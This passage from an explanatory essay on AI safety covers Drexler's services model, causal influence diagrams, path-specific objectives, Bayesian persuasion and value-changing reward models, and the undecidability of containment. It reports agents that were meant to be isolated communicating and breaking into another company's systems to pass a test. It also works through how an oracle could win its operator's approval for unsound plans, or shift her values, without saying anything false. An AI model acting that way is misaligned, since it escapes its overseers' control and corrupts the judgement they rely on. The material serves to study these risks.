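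Some system would have to combine the services, and Ngo most doubted that this system could stay bounded. To manage a complicated plan, it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to work for a very long time. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler could divide this system into smaller services too, but together they would have to perform as well as an undivided system. Ngo still thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than one pursuing unbounded goals, and he valued Drexler's model more as a research programme than as a forecast.

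Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, criticized the report for saying too little about the people who use the services. Drexler had told Dai that two problems Dai had raised about the safety of humans, as opposed to machines, were "critically important", but by Dai's count the final report gave such problems three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages. Drexler treated the main issue as what people might choose to do with their new abilities. Dai thought AI was likely to make human weaknesses worse even when nobody misuses it, and wanted researchers to ask how to design people and AI together to minimize the total risk.

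Shah was more hopeful, arguing that if people accept that these problems exist, they can build services to help with them. One service might estimate how disruptive a new technology will be, another might point out people's blind spots, and a third might check whether a plan closes off options that people could later want. Dai asked how anyone would build the first service, since there are few past examples to learn from and they may not apply well to unfamiliar technologies. A narrow system could easily miss something new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the technologies that people needed warning about.

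Shah said he had no detailed answer but expected AI to perform increasingly complex tasks as people learned to break them into simpler ones. Dai replied that the services most important for safety might then arrive late because they depend on so many others, and that it would be hard to keep people from using the simpler services in the meantime. Shah agreed that this seemed right.

The order in which AI services have developed since then supports Dai. AI is already more persuasive than expert humans, at least in short text conversations. No comparable service can tell an operator whether a moral argument is good, and researchers do not agree on how they would recognise such a service if it existed. Shah's proposal is still worth pursuing, since even a modest tool for pointing out blind spots would help a hospital planner. But nothing in Drexler's model would make such tools arrive in time.

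### From separate services to general models

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI released its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Many readers took him to mean that developers would train a separate system for each task. Instead, developers now train one large model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many tasks.

The difference affects how quickly services appear. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on a separate system for each task. Another spends $900 million on a general model and then $1 million to adapt it to each task. After spending $500 million, the first developer has 50 services and the second has none. After $1 billion, each has 100. Another $100 million buys the first developer 10 more services and the second 100 more. With a general model, almost all services may arrive soon after the first useful ones, leaving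 people much less time to adjust.

Drexler has since accepted that general models weaken his argument that a single broad system would be harder to build than many narrow ones. He still thinks that general abilities can support narrow roles, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a trial and criticise a budget, and developers can specialise it with further training or instructions. His forecast about approval models has also held up well, since language models can predict how people would react to a very wide range of actions. But a model that has learned to imitate all kinds of people can also imitate one who schemes, whatever task it was given.

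Dai had asked in 2019 why someone couldn't simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that people could still inspect the plans of such a system, which would make it safer than an agent whose goals nobody could see. In 2026, general models commonly work as agents that plan a task and use other software to complete it, and developers run many of them in teams. This is close to the system Dai described. The agents also take on different roles, as in Drexler's division of labour, but a single underlying model often fills most of those roles.

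In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR). For Drexler's argument about collusion, this means that designers can't assume communication is limited just because they intended it to be, and that having many systems is not much protection by itself.

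The finding does not refute the argument, because these agents did not meet its main conditions. According to Greenblatt's shorter post of the same title, most of them ran on one internal OpenAI model, and a second model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. They were closer to ten copies of one critic than to ten different critics, and they were agents working on long tasks, not oracles answering single questions. Nobody has run a comparable test with varied systems whose aims conflict. The finding does count against Drexler's expectation that developers would choose the safer conditions for practical reasons, because running many copies of the best available model is also practical.

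The case also bears on his claim that bounded tasks remove the motive for far-reaching plans. The agents had a bounded task, passing a test, yet they broke into another company's systems. This is the exception Shah had noted, in which a far-reaching step might help before the time runs out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that concentrating only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. Drexler would agree that secure environments are not enough. But a bounded task evidently doesn't always prevent far-reaching plans, so designers also need to limit the methods a system may use.

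A hospital that adopted Drexler's approach today might use one copy of a general model to propose how to allocate beds, a second to criticise the proposal and a third to predict whether the public would approve. If the model gives slightly too little weight to very old patients, all three copies may do so, and the planner will then see an unfair proposal that has passed two checks. Using models from different developers should help, although they may share some faults if they learned from much of the same text. The hospital could test for shared faults by planting unfair proposals among the real ones and counting how many pass every check.

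## Mathematical models of an AI that changes the values it serves

A hospital that plants unfair proposals to test its AI checkers needs a planner who can recognise unfairness. If he has relied on AI advice for years, the advice may have changed his sense of fairness, and the test will change with it. Mathematical models can show when an AI gains by changing the planner's values and where a designer has to make a moral judgement, but they can't establish what is fair.

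### Paths from an answer to a score

A causal influence diagram shows which things affect which. In the version used by Everitt and colleagues, some points in the diagram stand for the AI's decision and its reward, and the rest stand for facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. This is a diagram for an oracle that advises the planner on allocating beds and earns the score he gives it:

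```
                  +--> bed plan -----------+
oracle's answer --+                        +--> score
                  +--> planner's values ---+
                              ^
                              |
                  planner's original values
```

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something if and only if arrows lead from the decision to that thing, and from there to the reward. The planner's current values lie on such a path from the oracle's answer to its score, so the oracle may gain by changing them. His original values also affect the score, but no arrows lead from the answer to them, so the oracle cannot control them.

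The theorem is most useful when the diagram has no path, because then there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that some numbers would create an incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. A diagram of the counterfactual oracle has no path to the reward through a reader, but a diagram of the sealed room still has one through the operator's values.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to remove that path for a program that recommends posts. Designers reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks. The hospital could do the same by training a model on scores that the planner gave to 500 plans before he consulted the oracle. The oracle's reward would be the predicted score, so changing the planner's preferences would no longer raise it, but producing plans he would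 have liked originally still would.

The prediction has to describe the planner as he was before he read the oracle's answers. If the training data include scores he gave after months of reading them, those answers will still influence the reward. The oracle may also find plans that the model wrongly predicts he would like.

The method also depends on someone knowing which arrows to draw, and it works poorly when causes and effects change over time. The diagram leaves out side effects, so a plan could change the planner's values even when the diagram shows no incentive to change them.

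### Taking changed values out of the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method for removing an unwanted path from an AI's objective. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's values fit this description. People may not agree on how to rank values, and even if designers had a ranking, it might be wrong to let an AI push people up it. The method therefore removes any reward for changing people's values, even for the better.

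Let a be the oracle's answer and ā a harmless default answer. Let Z_a be the values the planner would hold after reading a, and Z_ā those he would hold after reading the default. An ordinary oracle maximises R(a, Z_a), the score the planner would really give. With a path-specific objective it maximises

R(a, Z_ā),

which is the score for the same answer from a planner whose values had developed as they would have after the default. Suppose the oracle is choosing between two answers.

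| Answer | Score by the values it produces | Score by the values after the default |
|---|---|---|
| A fair plan, plainly described | 6 | 6 |
| A cheaper plan, with a case for caring less about very old patients | 9 | 4 |

The ordinary oracle chooses the cheaper plan, which earns it 9 points. The oracle with the path-specific objective chooses the fair plan, because the cheaper one is worth only 4 points to a planner whose values the oracle has not changed.

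Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. When the researchers gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of making a random move at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

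They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is a weakness when an AI advises the same person for a year. If the oracle accidentally shifts the planner's values on Monday, it may treat the shifted values as its starting point on Tuesday. It would then have no reason to shift them back, although it wouldn't try to shift them further.

A second experiment used a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

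The method is therefore safe only if values are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already think for themselves under pressure from many sides. That is plausible for someone who hears many opinions, but less so for a planner who consults one oracle every day. The unprompted shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured is also evidence against assuming stability, although it soon faded.

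The objective is also hard to use over more than one step, because designers have to know what the planner's values would have become without the oracle's answers. They cannot learn this from experiments alone, so they need to simulate the planner or make further assumptions about him.

### What an adviser can do without lying

A model from economics shows how much an AI could gain from a reader who reasons perfectly and is told nothing false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

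With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads to convictions for the guilty 30 per cent. But the prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. These are the results for 100 defendants:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
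| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 people with an incriminating result, half are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60 per cent of all defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent, even though she reasons correctly and the prosecutor does not lie.

The prosecutor's strategy also works for an oracle that earns reward when its operator approves a research plan. If 30 of every 100 plans are sound, the oracle can propose a test that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound plans. An operator who approves any plan that is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound will then approve all 60 that pass, half of which are unsound. A check on the oracle's honesty would find nothing wrong, because the oracle described the test and its results accurately.

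There is a limit to what the oracle can achieve in this way. A rational reader's beliefs must average out to where they started. Here she is 50 per cent confident in 60 cases and certain that the plan is unsound in the other 40, so her average confidence is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent. If p is the share of sound plans and t is the confidence she requires, and p is below t, the oracle can win approval for at most a share

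p / t.

If the operator requires 90 per cent confidence that a plan is sound, the oracle can get at most about 33 of every 100 plans approved (0.3 / 0.9), and 30 of those would be sound. A strict operator can therefore protect herself well even when the oracle designs the test.

Robertson studied a judge who thinks it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The prosecutor could benefit from persuasion even when the judge held this view extremely strongly, but not if the prosecutor underestimated how strongly she held it. Similarly, an oracle that designed its test for a 50 per cent threshold would get no approvals from an operator who required 90 per cent.

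The oracle also has to know what the operator believed at the start. If she thought only 20 per cent of plans were sound, passing the same test would raise her confidence to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7), or about 37 per cent, and she would reject them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. For cases with two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, it identifies the best investigation against the least favourable starting belief. An operator could make manipulation harder by keeping her starting beliefs private, but an oracle that talks to her every day could probably estimate them.

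The economist Karthik Tadepalli connected the model to worries about persuasive AI in a forum post (Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*). A commenter doubted that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases. A judge has to consider only two states, but a hospital's future has too many to list.

The model also gives the operator more protection than a real one would have. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) notes that the model assumes that people understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. An operator who wrongly believed that the oracle's test was perfect would approve every plan that passed, so the oracle could choose a test that all 100 plans would pass.

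The main limit here is that the model covers beliefs and not values. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) took the judge's preferences "as given". We can see how much this leaves out by letting the oracle change them. Let c be how bad the operator considers approving an unsound plan, compared with rejecting a sound one. Without any test, each plan is 30 per cent likely to be sound, so she approves it if

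0.3 ≥ 0.7 × c, which means c ≤ 3/7.

She starts with c = 1, where the best test could get only 60 of the 100 plans approved. If the oracle convinces her that approving an unsound plan is only 0.4 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, c falls to 0.4 and she approves all 100 without seeing any evidence. The beliefs a rational reader might hold after seeing evidence must average out to the belief she started with, but the mathematics doesn't constrain her values in this way, so an oracle could keep moving them in one direction.

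### Ten days under two sets of values

Most mathematical models of decision-making give the AI one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each thing it might do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a model in which the person's reward function can change. The model has a set of situations, a set of actions, and a set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state has its own reward function, and the AI's action can change both the situation and the person's mental state. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which mental state's reward function is used to evaluate it.

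Suppose a planner will use an oracle for ten days. If the oracle leaves his values alone, its help is worth 5 points a day to him. It could instead spend the first day changing his values and earn nothing that day. Its help for the other nine days would then be worth 8 points a day by his new values but only 1 point a day by his old ones.

| | Total by old values | Total by new values |
|---|---|---|
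| Leave his values alone | 10 × 5 = 50 | not applicable: he never holds them |
| Change his values on day one | 9 × 1 = 9 | 9 × 8 = 72 |

Changing the planner's values was the right choice judged by his new values, since he gets 72 points instead of the 50 he would have had, but it left him 41 points worse off judged by his old ones. More data would not settle which total to use, because the facts are already known.

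Comparing 72 with 50 also assumes that a point under the new values is worth as much as a point under the old ones. The new planner might score everything higher. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense.

They compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. Applied to the planner, these lead to different actions.

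| What the AI maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Each day's result, judged by that day's values | Changes him |
| All ten days, judged by his values at the end | Changes him |
| All ten days, judged by his values at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Each day's result, judged by the values he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone, if his values would not have changed by themselves |
| Each day's result by that day's values, with no influence on his values allowed | Leaves him alone |
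| Today's result only | Leaves him alone |
| All ten days, judged by one set of values the designer picks | Depends on the set |
| The best result among policies that no set of values rates below doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

Two of these objectives are close to common practice. Designing a recommendation system to maximize clicks over time means scoring each day by the user's values on that day. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on people's ratings closer to scoring by the final values, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

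Whether the AI gains by changing the planner also depends on the number of days. If each day's reward is judged by the planner's values on that day, leaving him alone for H days earns 5H, and changing him earns 8(H − 1). Leaving him alone earns more over two days (10 against 8), but changing him earns more over three days (16 against 15) or any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values and a predictable, irreversible change between them. If the person's average long-run reward after the change can be higher than any average achievable without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

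A short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but not all. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but make people lose trust in the service later. An AI that considers only today will use them, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues describe this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also help a system discover how to make its users addicted.

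### When old values block a good change

Always judging by the person's original values would have stopped the oracle from changing the planner, but it can also block good changes, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. The same numbers fit the charity's operator and the sound argument about fish. If the oracle spent the first day presenting the argument, the operator would then value its help with the charity's new programme at 8 points a day, while her old values would rate that help at 1. An oracle that judged by her old values would score presenting the argument at 9 and withholding it at 50, so it would keep the argument from her.

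Carroll and colleagues compare two stories in which an AI can change what a person values. In the first, the AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, and afterwards he rates them at −100 and 100. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

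The numbers may leave out something relevant, such as whether the AI deceived Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases. But they doubt that designers could include every morally relevant fact, and someone would still have to decide which facts matter. Accounts of moral progress could help with that decision, but they differ on changes such as the planner's.

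Judging by old values can also make a bad change permanent. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he begins to recover on his own, it will try to pull him back. Asking for his preferences again every month may not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist.

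Serving a person's original values doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave those values alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write. He comes to hate being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it is succeeding by his original values.

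Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table, which allows influence only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. This avoids choosing between the old planner and the new one. A language tutor might pass, since both the beginner and the fluent speaker may be glad of the lessons. The rule protects people from harmful influence, but it also blocks the argument about fish and, with it, much of the benefit of moral discussion. In many cases it permits only inaction.

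Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible reward function and how each action would change the person. Real designers know far less, but the assumption strengthens the argument, because even perfect knowledge would not settle whose values count. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

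### Limits on how fast values may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026) think designers should accept that AI will influence people's values and set limits on how it does so. Their workshop paper, *Constructive Alignment*, models a person's preferences in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being under five constraints. It should avoid creating lasting conflict between the layers, and the person should endorse the result when looking back. It can change their preferences only by a limited amount, and it should not increase factual errors that affect those preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

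Each constraint rules out something that another allows. Requiring endorsement in hindsight would allow the AI to change the planner's values, because he would rate the result at 72 by his new ones. The limit on influence might prevent that change. To apply the limit, designers compare the person's expected preferences on each day with those they would have had under a reference policy, such as a human tutor's, and add up the differences.

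Suppose the designers measure how much weight the planner gives to very old patients on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the oracle it would stay at 50, and with the oracle it falls by 1 point a day. The gap is 1 point on the first day and 10 on the tenth, so the total is

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 55.

A limit of 40 on the total would rule this out. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, intended to restrict the speed of change, but their formula restricts the size of the gap on any one day. If that limit were just above 5, the oracle could move the planner 5 points overnight, so the formula needs a separate limit on the change from one day to the next.

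The same budget would restrict a sound argument that moved the planner 10 points toward fairness. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is not enough when their existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. They also leave open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which reference policy to use. Their framework is most useful as a list of decisions that designers would have to make and defend, and they have not yet shown that a system built this way would protect anyone.

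Personalised AI makes those decisions more pressing. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average preferences produces a model that suits nobody particularly well. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent want careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will serve the minority badly. Gârbacea recognises that personalisation risks manipulation and value lock-in, and proposes to manage these risks by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

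Carroll and colleagues' model suggests that a personal assistant that keeps serving the preferences it first learned may hold its user to them, while one that updates its picture of the user every day and plans ahead may gain by making the user easier to please. Limits on dangerous content would not prevent either outcome, because each message could be harmless by itself.

### Why no test works for every program

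Instead of choosing the right objective, the hospital might inspect an AI before running it and reject any program that would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no such test can work for every program. Their paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021.

The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The question of whether a program will stop is called the halting problem, and mathematicians call such questions undecidable. The following steps show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

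1. Suppose a test can examine any program and always report correctly whether running it would harm someone.
2. Take any program T and run it where it can't affect anybody. We want to know whether T ever stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, shows the planner a message that would corrupt his values.
4. The new program does harm if T stops and does no harm if T runs forever.
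5. The test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the perfect test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a superintelligence that could run any computer program on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating those programs on that input, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

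The result rules out a test that is right about every possible program, but particular programs may still be provably safe. The same reasoning rules out a perfect test for whether software will crash, yet engineers prove that particular programs won't. They write those programs in a form that makes a proof possible, and they can refuse to use any program they can't prove safe. The hospital could do the same. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would not have to accept a harmful one.

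Limits on time and memory also change the problem. If the hospital stops the oracle after one minute, it is certain to stop, and someone could in principle run it on every permitted question and record the answers. If the questions can be a page long, there are far too many to test in practice. The obstacle is then a shortage of time rather than undecidability, and a shorter list of permitted questions would reduce it.

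A short list of approved answers can make the inspection unnecessary, because the hospital only has to check what the answers could do, not how the program chooses between them. This check is still difficult, but the difficulty comes from the hospital and its planner, not from Turing's theorem.

For changes in values, a perfect test would also need a definition of harm. A computer can calculate 50, 72 and 9 instantly, and the ten-day program certainly stops, but the hospital would still have to decide whether changing the planner's values had harmed him.
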